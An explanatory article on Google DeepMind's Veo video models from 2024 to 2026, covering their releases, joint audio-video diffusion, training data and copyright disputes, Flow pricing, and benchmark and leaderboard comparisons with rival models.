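# Google DeepMind's Veo video models and native audio generation

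## The Veo models from 2024 to 2026

Veo is a family of models from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, that generate short video clips from written descriptions called prompts. Google announced the first Veo in May 2024 and has since released Veo 2, Veo 3, Veo 3.1 and a cheaper Veo 3.1 Lite. Clips from the first two versions were silent. Veo 3, released in May 2025, added speech, sound effects and background noise. Google still offered Veo 3.1 in December 2026, but by then it recommended a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, for most video work.

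### What goes in and what comes out

Text-to-video means generating a clip from a written description alone. The model creates every frame rather than editing together existing footage. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a still image, often as the first frame, and the text describes what should happen next. For example, someone might upload a photograph of a parked car and ask for it to pull away as rain begins. Native audio is sound that the same model generates in the same process as the video. Without it, someone has to add the sound afterwards, by hand or with a second model.

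Resolution is the number of pixels in each frame. A 720p frame measures 1,280 by 720 pixels, a 1080p frame 1,920 by 1,080, and a 4K frame 3,840 by 2,160, which is nine times as many pixels as 720p. Frame rate is the number of frames per second. Veo 3.1 produces 24, the usual rate in cinema, so an eight-second clip has 192 frames and a one-minute clip would have 1,440. People and objects have to look consistent across all the frames in a clip. At 1080p, eight seconds of video contains almost 400 million pixels, which helps explain why providers limit length and resolution first.

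### Veo and Veo 2

Google presented Veo on 14 May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference. In *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, Google promised 1080p video in a wide range of styles, with clips that could run longer than a minute. The model accepted text, images or video as prompts, and further prompts for edits, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo Video Generator and Imagen 3 Try to Keep Up* (2024). At the event, Google also showed footage that it described as raw output.

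Hardly anyone outside Google could test Veo at first. Google let a few selected creators into a private preview inside VideoFX, an experimental video tool, and opened a waitlist for others. Thurrott's *Google Announces Veo 2, Imagen 3 Update, and Whisk* dates Veo's release to the beginning of December 2024, also as a private preview. The two accounts are consistent if the earlier access for invited creators does not count as a release.

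Google replaced the first Veo with Veo 2 the same December, a couple of weeks after releasing the original to a closed group. In *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3*, Google wrote that the new model handled physics and human movement and expression better. Users could also ask for a genre, a lens or a cinematic effect by name. Google said Veo 2 could make videos at up to 4K resolution and up to minutes long.

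Users could generate only much shorter, lower-resolution clips than Google advertised. Digital Trends' *Google strikes back with an answer to OpenAI’s Sora launch* gave the maximum length as two minutes, six times the 20 seconds of OpenAI's rival model Sora, but noted that Veo 2's limits were theoretical. VideoFX, which still had a waitlist, capped Veo 2 clips at eight seconds and 720p. That is a fifteenth of the advertised length and a ninth of the 4K resolution, or less than one per cent of the pixels in the advertised maximum. The announced figures may well describe what the model could do inside Google, where the cost of computing for users was not a concern, but they were close to useless as a guide to the product.

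Veo 2 became generally available, without a waitlist, in April 2025. In its release notes for the Gemini API, the interface through which outside programs call Google's models, Google dates the release to 9 April, for both text-to-video and image-to-video. Paying subscribers to the Gemini chatbot also got access that month. Data Phoenix's *Google introduces Veo 2 for video generation in Gemini and Whisk* reports that they could make eight-second clips at 720p in landscape format, up to a monthly limit that Google did not specify. The length and resolution of the clips had not increased since December.

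### Veo 3 and Veo 3.1

*Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025) announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025, together with Flow, a film-making tool built around it. The main change was sound, while clips still ran for eight seconds.

Veo 3 has several release dates because Google sells its models through channels with different schedules, so pages that give different dates are often all correct. Business customers use Google Cloud, where the version history in *Veo 3* lists a preview on the day of the announcement and a general release on 29 July 2025. (A preview is an early version with limited support, which Google may change or withdraw.) Developers using the Gemini API got a preview on 17 July, followed by image-to-video and a faster variant, Veo 3 Fast, on 31 July. The general release on the API came on 9 September, with lower prices and new settings for aspect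 ratio and resolution.

Veo 3.1 followed on 15 October 2025, as a paid preview for developers and also in the Gemini app and Flow. Fortin, Cobo and Vernade (2025), in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*, describe richer native audio, from conversation to synchronized sound effects, and better results when the user starts from an image. The release also gave users three new controls:

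- They can extend a clip that Veo has already made, asking the model to carry on from where it stops.
- They can supply up to three reference images, for instance to show what a character should look like.
- They can fix both the first and the last frame and leave the model to fill in the movement between them.

Extension matters most because a single generation is limited to eight seconds. Users can now build a longer scene piece by piece, though a face or a room may change at each join. Google also added four- and six-second settings, which suit quick cuts and cheap trials.

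On 13 January 2026 Google added 4K output, which it had promised thirteen months earlier in the Veo 2 announcement, and expanded support for portrait video. According to the specifications in Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*, only the standard model offers 4K, while the Fast variant is limited to 1080p. Users can generate up to four clips per prompt, prompts must be in English, and clips made from reference images must run the full eight seconds. The specifications also list audio as "not supported", although Google's developer guide describes Veo 3.1 as a model with native audio. The entry probably refers to separate sound files, since the soundtrack is part of the video file.

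Veo 3.1 Lite, the latest addition, reached the Gemini API as a preview on 31 March 2026 and Google Cloud two days later. Google describes it as its most cost-efficient video model at the time, meant for rapid trial and error and for applications that generate many clips. It offers the same three clip lengths, at up to 1080p. In early December 2026 it was still a preview on Google Cloud.

| Model | Announced | Clip length | Resolution | Sound | Access |
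|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | May 2024 | Over a minute, by Google's account | 1080p | No | Selected creators; private preview in December 2024 |
| Veo 2 | December 2024 | "Minutes" in the announcement, 8 seconds in use | 4K in the announcement, 720p in VideoFX and the Gemini app | No | Waitlist at first; general from April 2025 |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | 8 seconds; 4 and 6 added later | Below 4K | Yes | Google Cloud preview in May 2025; general from July (Google Cloud) and September (Gemini API) |
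| Veo 3.1 | October 2025 | 4, 6 or 8 seconds, extendable | 720p or 1080p; 4K from January 2026 | Yes | Gemini API, Gemini app and Flow at launch; general on Google Cloud from November 2025 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | March 2026 | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 720p or 1080p | Yes | Preview for developers and businesses |

### Shutdowns

Google runs the Veo models on its own servers and does not distribute copies, so nobody can use a version after Google shuts it down. Google retires versions quickly. It scheduled the Veo 3 previews on the Gemini API to close on 12 November 2025, four weeks after Veo 3.1 appeared, and the stable versions of Veo 2 and Veo 3.0 to close on 30 June 2026. Google Cloud was telling customers by April to move to Veo 3.1 before the June deadline, but Google did not add the notice to the Gemini API release notes until 15 June.

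A September entry in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google now described Veo 2 as shut down on 30 June. Veo 3.0, the first Veo model to generate sound, was scheduled to shut down on the same date. If Google kept to that schedule, the stable version of Veo 3.0 was available through the Gemini API for less than ten months. This is awkward for researchers, among others, because nobody can rerun an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

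Google Cloud lists the retirement date of the standard and Fast versions of Veo 3.1 as 4 May 2027 "or later", so that day is the earliest possible end. A Google Cloud table of model lifecycles from spring 2026 listed no retirement date for Veo 3.1. The 2027 date applies only to Google Cloud's own platform, and Google notes that models may remain available through the Gemini API after it. Veo 3.1 Lite has no listed date.

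### Gemini Omni as the successor

Google introduced Gemini Omni in May 2026. It adds video generation to Gemini, the company's main family of general-purpose models and the one behind its chatbot, which could already understand video. Users can combine text, images, audio and video in one request, then revise the result in conversation, for example by changing the background or a character, without starting again. Google released the first Omni model, Omni Flash, in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts, according to its *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Developers got a preview on 30 June 2026, the date Google had set for retiring Veo 2 and Veo 3.0. The preview version made clips of three to ten seconds at 720p.

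Google's product page, *Gemini Omni*, states that Omni "will replace Veo in the Gemini app", but the company keeps both models for developers. As of late October 2026, Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* advised developers to use Omni Flash by default, saying that it produces more coherent video, keeps characters more consistent and accepts more kinds of input. Google reserves Veo 3.1 for extending scenes, controlling the last frame and older software already built around it. Google DeepMind's own page, also titled *Gemini Omni*, lists Veo under "Specialized models", next to its music and robotics models.

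Two of those three reasons for keeping Veo had already weakened by the time of that advice. Omni 1.1 Flash, which Google released for general use on 27 August 2026, can extend a scene, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. It can also generate the movement between a given first and last frame. The same release added 1080p and 4K output, which Omni produces by upscaling a smaller picture. Veo may still do some of these jobs better, and Google's guide does not compare the two function by function. But judging only by the listed features, the remaining reason to keep Veo 3.1 is mainly that people have already built things on it.

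Omni has since passed Veo on clip length as well. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced clips of up to 15 seconds on 5 November 2026, at a 30 per cent lower price. Fifteen seconds is nearly double what Veo offers in one generation and a quarter of the minute that Google spoke of in May 2024. Users can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. In the Gemini app the new model was at first only for Google AI Ultra subscribers, while Flow and the video editor Google Vids offered at least part of it free. According to Google's developer notes, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, extension can bring a clip to 30 seconds in total, and the model accepts up to six reference images, twice as many as Veo 3.1.

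Google has not released a Veo 4. Its developer notes up to 3 December 2026 list no such model, and Google Cloud still described Veo 3.1 that week as its latest line of video generation models. A website that offers "Veo 4" is selling something else under that name. Some of the confusion may be accidental, because Google released several products numbered 4 that autumn, including the Gemini 4 models and Genie 4. Genie 4, which Google released to developers on 19 November, generates interactive worlds as live video with sound.

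## Making a clip with sound

Suppose someone wants a scene for a short thriller and types this prompt:

> It is night in a small kitchen. A woman in a yellow raincoat comes in and the door slams behind her. She looks at the table and says, "He was here an hour ago. The kettle is still warm." Rain hits the window and a clock ticks.

To turn those 43 words into a video file, Veo 3 expands the text, generates a compressed version of the picture and sound together, and then decodes each into its final form. The main public accounts of this process are Google's *Veo* (a technical report on Veo 3) and *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025). Both describe the architecture in only a few paragraphs and cover safety at much greater length.

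### The prompt rewriter

A language model called the prompt rewriter expands the prompt before the video model receives it. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, it can add visual description, camera movements, a transcription of speech and sound effects. For the kitchen scene, it might add a slow move towards the table, the colour of the lamp and the rattle of the door frame. Google warns that clips may look worse and match the prompt less closely without this step, and its instructions for turning the rewriter off cover only Veo 2. Google also says the API returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so the writer of the kitchen prompt would not see the expanded version.

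The rewriter makes it hard to tell which part of the system produced a result. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Veo 3 visual puzzles through Google Cloud and treated the rewriter and the video model as one black box. They thought the rewriter's language model had probably solved some of the puzzles, such as a Sudoku. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own could not reliably find the answer from the image. Film-makers have a milder version of this problem, since an unwanted camera move might come from either component.

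### Compressing the picture and the sound

Each clip in that experiment was eight seconds long at 720p. Its 192 frames, each 1,280 by 720 pixels, contained about 177 million pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a clip consisted of more than 530 million numbers.

Veo 3 works on latents, a much smaller set of numbers than the original video and audio. One autoencoder produces the video latents and another produces the audio latents. Each has two neural networks trained together: an encoder that compresses the data into latents and a decoder that rebuilds the original from them as closely as it can. The video latents are arranged by time, height and width, and the audio latents by time only.

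Google has not published the compression factors, but eightfold compression in each of time, height and width, for example, would leave 24 × 90 × 160 = 345,600 positions, one for every 512 pixels. Each position holds several numbers, so the amount of data falls by less than a factor of 512. With 16 numbers per position, the clip would come to 5.5 million numbers, about a hundredth of the original. The reduction in computation can be larger. Veo 3 uses a transformer, a type of network in which each position can use information from the others. If every position uses information from every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of positions, so cutting the positions by a factor of 512 would cut the pairs by a factor of about 262,000.

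Heavy compression in time makes synchronization harder, though. In this example, each step along the time axis covers eight frames, or a third of a second. According to Sony AI's *Unlocking the Future of Video to Audio Synthesis Inside the MMAudio Model*, people can notice a mismatch between sound and picture of only 25 milliseconds, which is less than the length of a single frame (about 42 milliseconds). The numbers at that step therefore have to encode when, within that third of a second, the door slams shut, and both decoders have to reproduce that moment accurately.

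### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion is a way of generating data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Latent diffusion does this with latents instead of pixels. During training, engineers take a real clip with a caption, encode it, mix random noise into the latents and have the network predict what noise they added. The standard recipe is:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

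$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

- $z_0$ stands for the clean latents of a training clip, and $c$ for its caption in numerical form.
- $\epsilon$ is noise of the same size as $z_0$, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.
- $t$ is a randomly chosen step, with more noise at higher steps, and $z_t$ is the noisy version of the latents at that step.
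- $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t$ rises. At 0.25, for instance, the mixture contains the clean latents multiplied by 0.5 and the noise multiplied by about 0.87.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.
- The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over clips, captions, steps and noise.
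- $L(\theta)$ is the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce.

In Veo 3 the latents include both video and audio, so $z_0$ is a pair $(v_0, a_0)$. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \epsilon^v - \epsilon^v_\theta(v_t,a_t,t,c)\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon^a - \epsilon^a_\theta(v_t,a_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The superscripts mark the video and audio parts. Both predictions depend on the noisy picture $v_t$ and the noisy sound $a_t$. If doors in the training clips usually bang as they close, the network can lower its error by using the picture and the sound to help predict each other.

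This is the textbook form, and Veo's may differ. Google has not published the exact loss, the size of the network, the number of denoising steps or how it weights sound against picture. The weighting could matter a good deal because video latents probably contain far more numbers than audio latents, so a plain sum would count errors in the picture much more heavily.

To generate the kitchen scene, the system fills both sets of latents with pure noise. The transformer then removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the expanded prompt, until the latents are clean. The video decoder turns the video latents into 192 frames, and the audio decoder turns the audio latents into a waveform, the series of values that drives a loudspeaker. The finished file contains both. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so the same prompt can produce a good take and then a useless one. Developers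 can supply a seed, a number that fixes the starting noise, to repeat a result.

### Joint generation and video-to-audio

Joint denoising helps with timing because the picture and the sound can both still change as they form together. If the half-formed video seems to show the door closing after two seconds, the network can put the slam there, or it can shift the door to fit the sound. Similarly, the words in the line about the kettle affect the mouth and the voice at once.

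A cascaded system generates the video and the sound one after the other. *3MDiT* (2025) describes both orders, a silent video followed by matching sound and a soundtrack followed by matching video. *MOVA* (2026), which presents an open-source joint model, criticizes cascaded systems because the first output can influence the second but not the reverse. For example, a model that adds sound to a finished clip cannot shift a door's movement by three frames to fit the sound.

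Google DeepMind had built a cascaded system a year before Veo 3. *Generating audio for video* (2024) describes a video-to-audio model that encodes a finished clip, then uses diffusion to refine random noise into sound, guided by the video and an optional text prompt. A decoder turns the result into a waveform. The team also tried an autoregressive approach, which generates a sequence piece by piece, but found that diffusion gave the most realistic sound. They trained the model on video and audio, along with AI-written descriptions of the sounds and transcripts of the speech.

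Speech was especially hard to match to the video. The researchers could give their audio model a transcript, but the video model might never have received it, so the characters might mouth different words or none. Google DeepMind called the lip-sync "uncanny". Flaws in the picture could also noticeably lower the quality of the sound. Veo 3 avoids the transcript problem in principle, because a single process generates the voice and the mouth movements from the same prompt.

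Video-to-audio is still the better tool for some jobs. It works on any footage, including archive material and silent films. A user can try as many soundtracks as they like without changing a frame, and can name sounds to aim for or avoid. With a joint model, a user who likes the picture but not the music may have to regenerate the whole clip and lose the performance. Joint generation suits dialogue and sharp, visible events like the slam. Timing matters much less for rain and a ticking clock, so a user can add those sounds later with little loss.

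Training a model on both video and audio does not guarantee that the two will be well synchronized. *Harmony* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the start of generation, when picture and sound are both pure noise and neither can do much to guide the other. It proposes also training the model on two easier tasks, generating video from finished audio and audio from finished video. *OmniVAE* (2026) attributes the problem to the use of separate autoencoders for video and audio, because the network then has to learn which sounds belong to which images. That criticism applies to Veo 3, one of the systems the paper lists. Even so, *VABench* (2025) found that joint models generally did better than a video model paired with a separate audio model.

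Researchers outside Google know little about how Veo 3 connects video and audio inside its transformer. Google mentions only a single transformer-based network, which could describe quite different designs. Many open models use two parallel streams that exchange information. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), for example, starts its video stream from an existing video model and trains the audio stream from scratch.

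### Training data and YouTube

Google trained Veo 3 on video, audio and images. It used several Gemini models to caption the clips at different levels of detail, so one clip might have both a one-line summary and a long description. Google filtered out unsafe captions and personal information, and screened the videos for quality, safety and compliance. It also removed exact duplicates and clips with very similar content, to reduce the risk that Veo would reproduce particular clips. Neither the technical report nor the model card states where the videos came from, how many hours of footage there were or what licences covered them.

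The best evidence about the source of Veo's training data comes from Google's answers to the press. In June 2025 CNBC reported that Google was using YouTube videos to train Gemini and Veo 3. Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI* reports that Google confirmed this but said it used only a subset and honoured its agreements with creators. YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, so even one per cent would be more than 200 million. The trade publication Net Influencer quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the company had "always used YouTube content to make our products better". Several leading creators told CNBC that they had not known about the training.

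Creators cannot opt out of this use, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* explains that the site's AI training setting covers third-party companies, not Google, so a creator who refuses all of them can still have videos in Veo's training data.

Disney has made the most direct copyright complaint about Veo. In a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, it named Veo among other Google products and alleged infringement on a "massive scale". Disney demanded that Google stop copying its characters, block further infringing output and identify which Disney works it had used for training, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*. Google removed the videos Disney had flagged, some made with Veo 3, but the removals did not address the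 demand about training data. Google defended its training in general terms, saying it uses "public data from the open web", according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist*. HotHardware judged at the time that a larger lawsuit was on hold.

The nearest court cases concern other products or companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) reports that independent musicians sued Google in March 2026 over its music generator, Lyria 3. Authors and visual artists are suing over Google's generative models more broadly, and the licences Google already holds could make it harder to treat all of them as one class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

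In autumn 2026, judges refused to dismiss YouTube creators' suits accusing two of Google's rivals, ByteDance and Runway, of scraping YouTube videos to train video models. The ByteDance case rests partly on the claim that the company bypassed YouTube's technical protections. That argument would be awkward to use against Google, which owns YouTube and doesn't need to bypass them.

### Directing a shot in Flow

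Film-makers can use these models in Flow without writing code, and they put sound cues in the same prompt as the description of the picture. The examples in Google's *Flow Help Centre* include an ice cream van in the background and a captain who turns to the ocean and says "we set sail at daybreak!" The kitchen prompt follows that pattern, with a named speaker, the line in quotation marks and the background sounds at the end.

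The user can upload reference images, which Flow calls ingredients, to keep the woman in the raincoat looking the same from shot to shot. Google recommends a plain background for people and objects, and text that explains how to use each image. A picture of the kitchen that includes another person may give worse results. The user can also supply a start frame, an end frame or both, and describe the action in between. For example, the start frame could show the closed door and the end frame could show the woman at the table.

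These controls did not all work with sound at first. In June 2025, Veo 3 could generate speech in Flow only from text, and it muted speech in clips that began from an uploaded image. Google's list of updates shows that speech became available for clips made from images on 1 July. In October, Veo 3.1 added sound to clips made with reference images, paired frames or extension. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) also reported that users had made more than 275 million videos in Flow's first five months.

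Flow's original Extend feature continued a shot from its last 24 frames, or one second of video. Anything that left the picture earlier was not in the model's input. If the raincoat was out of view for that second, it could plausibly come back a different shade. Jump To started a new shot from the last frame alone, to carry a character into a new setting. According to Google, users can also save any frame as an image to reuse later, and arrange and trim their clips in Scenebuilder, Flow's simple editor.

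### What a usable shot costs

Flow charges credits for every clip it generates, including those the user discards. It does not charge when a generation fails outright, according to a copy of Google's Flow help text from early 2026, but it presumably does charge for a clip with a clear picture and garbled dialogue. The expected cost of a usable clip is therefore the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts the user keeps.

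The table uses Google's prices from late November 2026 for users without an Ultra subscription, and assumes they keep one clip in four. That share is only an illustration, and a difficult scene could easily need more attempts.

| Model, eight-second clip | One attempt | One usable shot | Eight usable shots (64 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Quality | 100 credits | 400 | 3,200 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 20 | 80 | 640 |
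| Veo 3.1 Lite | 10 | 40 | 320 |
| Omni Flash 1.2, 720p | 24 | 96 | 768 |
| Omni Flash 1.2, 360p | 8 | 32 | 256 |

A Google AI Pro subscriber gets 1,000 credits a month, plus 50 a day that expire if unused. The monthly credits would pay for two usable shots with Veo 3.1 Quality or 25 with Lite. The $100 Ultra plan includes 10,000 credits, so each credit costs one cent and a usable Quality shot costs about $4. The cheapest option in the table is to draft with Omni at 360p, because paying subscribers can then enlarge clips of up to ten seconds to 1080p at no extra charge.

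Veo's prices in Flow have barely changed. Google's *Flow 6/09/25 Update* (2025) already listed the Fast version of Veo 3 at 20 credits, a fifth of the Quality price. Omni's prices have changed much more, with an eight-second clip at 720p costing 25 credits in August 2026, 12 with Omni 1.1 and then 24 with Omni 1.2. Nangia had advertised Omni 1.2 as 30 per cent cheaper, but that discount evidently did not carry over to Flow credits.

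### What goes wrong

Google documented several problems with sound soon after Veo 3's release. Some clips had no sound. Speech came out better with slightly longer transcripts, so a single shouted word was riskier than the full sentence about the kettle. Flow also muted speech by characters who appeared to be children. Dialogue could trigger unrequested subtitles, which were probably often misspelled, since Google's testers found Veo 3 poor at generating text.

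The picture has faults too. Google names consistency in complex scenes and complex motion as a known limitation. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo might move the camera or animate people when asked for a simple edit to a still image. Longer films are also prone to drift, where a character's face or clothes change gradually from clip to clip. Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, published in September 2026, describes "identity drift and cascading failures" in systems that produce a film step by step. An error in one clip can become the starting point for the next. According to Oberoi, Google was still promising more natural speech and better visual consistency with Omni 1.2 in November.

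### Flow in late 2026

Android Authority's *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos* (2026) describes Flow as a broader creative studio that has expanded beyond Veo. Flow now generates images and edits uploaded footage, and Google's help pages also cover personal avatars and a music tool. An assistant called the Flow Agent can make several variations of a shot from one request. With Omni, users can choose a character's voice and keep it across clips, which is not possible with reference images.

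Google has meanwhile been removing Veo models from Flow. It retired Veo's Extend feature on 5 November 2026, so only paying subscribers can now extend clips, and they must use Omni. Veo 3.1 Fast and Quality are scheduled for removal from Flow on 5 December, although Google Cloud will keep both for business customers until at least May 2027. Veo 3.1 Lite, the cheapest version, is the only Veo model Google plans to keep in Flow after 5 December.

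## Judging the clips and comparing them with rivals

The usual way to compare two video models is to give both the same prompt and show people the two clips side by side, without saying which model made which. The raters choose the clip they prefer or say they have no preference. They may also answer a narrower question, such as which clip follows the prompt more closely. Their choices over hundreds of prompts give each model a win rate. There is no right answer to check the raters against, so in the kitchen scene one person may vote for the more convincing face and another for the better slam.

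### Google's own tests

When Google DeepMind announced Veo 2 in December 2024, it reported that raters preferred the model to Sora Turbo, the version of Sora OpenAI had released a week earlier, by 59 per cent to 27 (Meyer, 2024, *Google DeepMind's new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI's Sora*). The other 14 per cent presumably had no preference. Without them, Veo 2 won about 69 per cent of the time. Google claimed similar wins over Meta's Movie Gen and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Slightly under 50 per cent preferred Veo 2 to Kling 1.5, from China's Kuaishou, but Veo 2 could still have won if enough raters were undecided.

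Google tested Veo 3 on MovieGenBench, a public set of prompts from Meta, with 1,003 for video alone and 527 for video with sound. The rivals for video alone included Movie Gen, Kling 2.0, Runway Gen-3, Alibaba's Wan 2.1, a MiniMax model and Sora. For video with sound, they were Movie Gen, Wan 2.1, Kling 2.0, and Kling 2.0 with a soundtrack from MMAudio, a video-to-audio model. Google also tested image-to-video on 355 pairs of images and prompts from another public benchmark, VBench. Google reported that Veo 3 came first in overall preference and in following prompts, but the text of the model card doesn't say by what percentage.

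Google's control over these tests is probably a bigger weakness than chance. With one vote for each of 1,003 prompts, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and with 527 it is about four. Using a competitor's public prompts made it harder for Google to pick scenes that suited its model. But Google chose the rival versions, the settings and the raters, and anyone can tune a model to prompts that are already public. Some of the rival clips came ready-made with the benchmark, and a finished clip doesn't show how many attempts it took. Showcase videos are even weaker evidence, because a company can generate a scene fifty times and publish the best one.

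### Sora

Both of Google's tests involved a silent Sora, and in the second Google compared only the picture. OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates its own sound, in September 2025. For the contest after that, the best evidence comes from independent leaderboards, where people vote between two anonymous clips. The operators turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

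$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, a lead of 24 points gives 53 per cent and a lead of 100 gives 64 per cent.

Google was slightly ahead of OpenAI that winter. On LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), Google held the top three places on 10 December, and OpenAI's best model was fourth, 26 points behind the leader. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a copy of the February table, lists the 1080p version of Veo 3.1 at 1392 points and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at 1368. Veo 3.1 without the 1080p label had only 1370, so much of the lead may have come from a sharper picture. The original Veo 3 and the standard Sora 2 were level at 1340.

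OpenAI then retreated, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, from spring 2026, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, added its Seedance 2.0 model to the video editor CapCut. Sora 2 Pro's rating hardly changed, and a copy of the table published by the blog Agentpedia lists it at 1365 on 10 June. By then several newer models had overtaken both Sora and Veo.

### Veo 3.1 on the leaderboards in 2026

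On 6 March 2026, Google still held the first three places on Arena (2026), the new name of LMArena. By 12 May, ByteDance was first with 1457 points and Alibaba second with 1435, while Google's best model was third with 1372. Google's top score had dropped by only nine points since March, so Google fell behind because voters liked the new Chinese models much more, not because Veo had become noticeably worse.

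A second leaderboard showed the same gap for clips with sound. In mid-June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and Veo 3.1 was fourth at 1,094. Gemini Omni Flash was not yet on that list. It had entered Arena's leaderboard in first place with 1,527 points, according to Agentpedia's copy, but that score was based on only 2,649 votes, compared with more than 34,000 for Seedance.

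By 26 October 2026, Veo 3.1 ranked 13th for image-to-video with sound on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. The table shows the top five and the two Veo models. The win rates against Veo 3.1 are calculated with the Elo formula.

| Model | Place | Elo | Expected wins against Veo 3.1 | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1 | 1140 | 66% | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max | 2 | 1138 | 65% | $2.55 |
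| Seedance 2.5 | 3 | 1138 | 65% | $34.12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 4 | 1132 | 65% | $9.12 |
| Wan 3.0 | 5 | 1127 | 64% | $12.00 |
| Veo 3.1 | 13 | 1028 | – | $24.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 15 | 1017 | 48% | $7.20 |

The order of the first five means little, because each rating has a margin of error of 15 to 17 points. Google was therefore still in the leading group, but with Omni rather than Veo. Omni 1.2 came out ten days later. Three of the other four models are Chinese. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that MiniMax has released the weights of H3, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. On this evidence, even someone committed to Veo has little reason to pay for the standard version, which costs more than three times as much as Fast and would win only about 52 per cent of direct comparisons with it.

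These ratings mix everything a viewer might like or dislike. Someone may vote for a clip without noticing that the thunder was late or that the guitarist played the wrong note.

### Sound quality, match and timing

Sound can go wrong in three fairly independent ways. It may be noisy or unnatural, wrong for the prompt or the picture, or badly timed. *VABench*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, measures these separately. It uses 778 text prompts and 521 images, and scores the resulting clips on 15 measures. Eight come from specialized programs, such as a lip-sync detector, and seven from a general AI model that answers questions about each clip. The Veo model it tested was Veo 3 Fast.

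| Text-to-video with sound | Veo 3 Fast | Sora 2 | Wan 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: naturalness of speech | 3.07 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
| Quality: sound in general | 3.54 | 2.87 | 3.06 |
| Match: sound and prompt | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.303 |
| Match: sound and picture | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.210 |
| Timing: estimated offset in seconds (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Timing: lip-sync | 3.29 | 2.66 | 3.67 |

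Veo had the best sound and the best match, while Alibaba's Wan 2.5 had the best timing. A cascaded system, the video model Seedance 1.0 Lite with sound added by MMAudio, also beat Veo on general timing, with an average offset of 0.48 seconds. But it scored only 1.74 on lip-sync, about half of Veo's score. So joint generation had a large advantage for speech in this test, but a system that adds the sound afterwards could time other events just as well.

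*VABench* also tried 116 prompts that asked for different sounds on the left and right. None of the three joint models could do this reliably. When asked for waves on the left and seagulls on the right, Veo 3 moved the sound between the channels without separating the two sources. It did better with a pair of racing cars. The pitch of the engines rose and fell as they passed, and the louder channel matched the position of the car. The prompt asked for the change in pitch but did not mention left and right.

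The automatic judge can contradict itself. One prompt in *VABench*'s supplement describes a quiet street at dawn with a distant bus, a bird, clinking milk bottles and a jogger. The judge marked Veo 3 down because the bus was inaudible, then credited the same clip with a soundscape that included the bus. The researchers found a strong correlation between the judge's scores and human opinion, but they used six evaluators and only three systems.

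Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AVGen-Bench*, tested the newer Veo 3.1 on 235 longer prompts, including advertisements, cooking lessons and film trailers. The three aspects of sound came apart here too:

- **Quality.** Veo 3.1 Fast scored 6.64 out of 10 for sound production, and the standard version, which the benchmark calls Quality, scored 6.77. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro led with 7.48.
- **Match.** Veo was clearly the best at speech, with 94.5 and 96.1 out of 100 for saying the right words intelligibly. Sora 2 scored 88.6.
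- **Timing.** Veo 3.1 Fast was off by 0.21 seconds on average for general sounds, level with Kling 2.6 for first place. Its lip movements were off by 2.4 frames, or about a tenth of a second. The Quality version did worse, with 3.6 frames.

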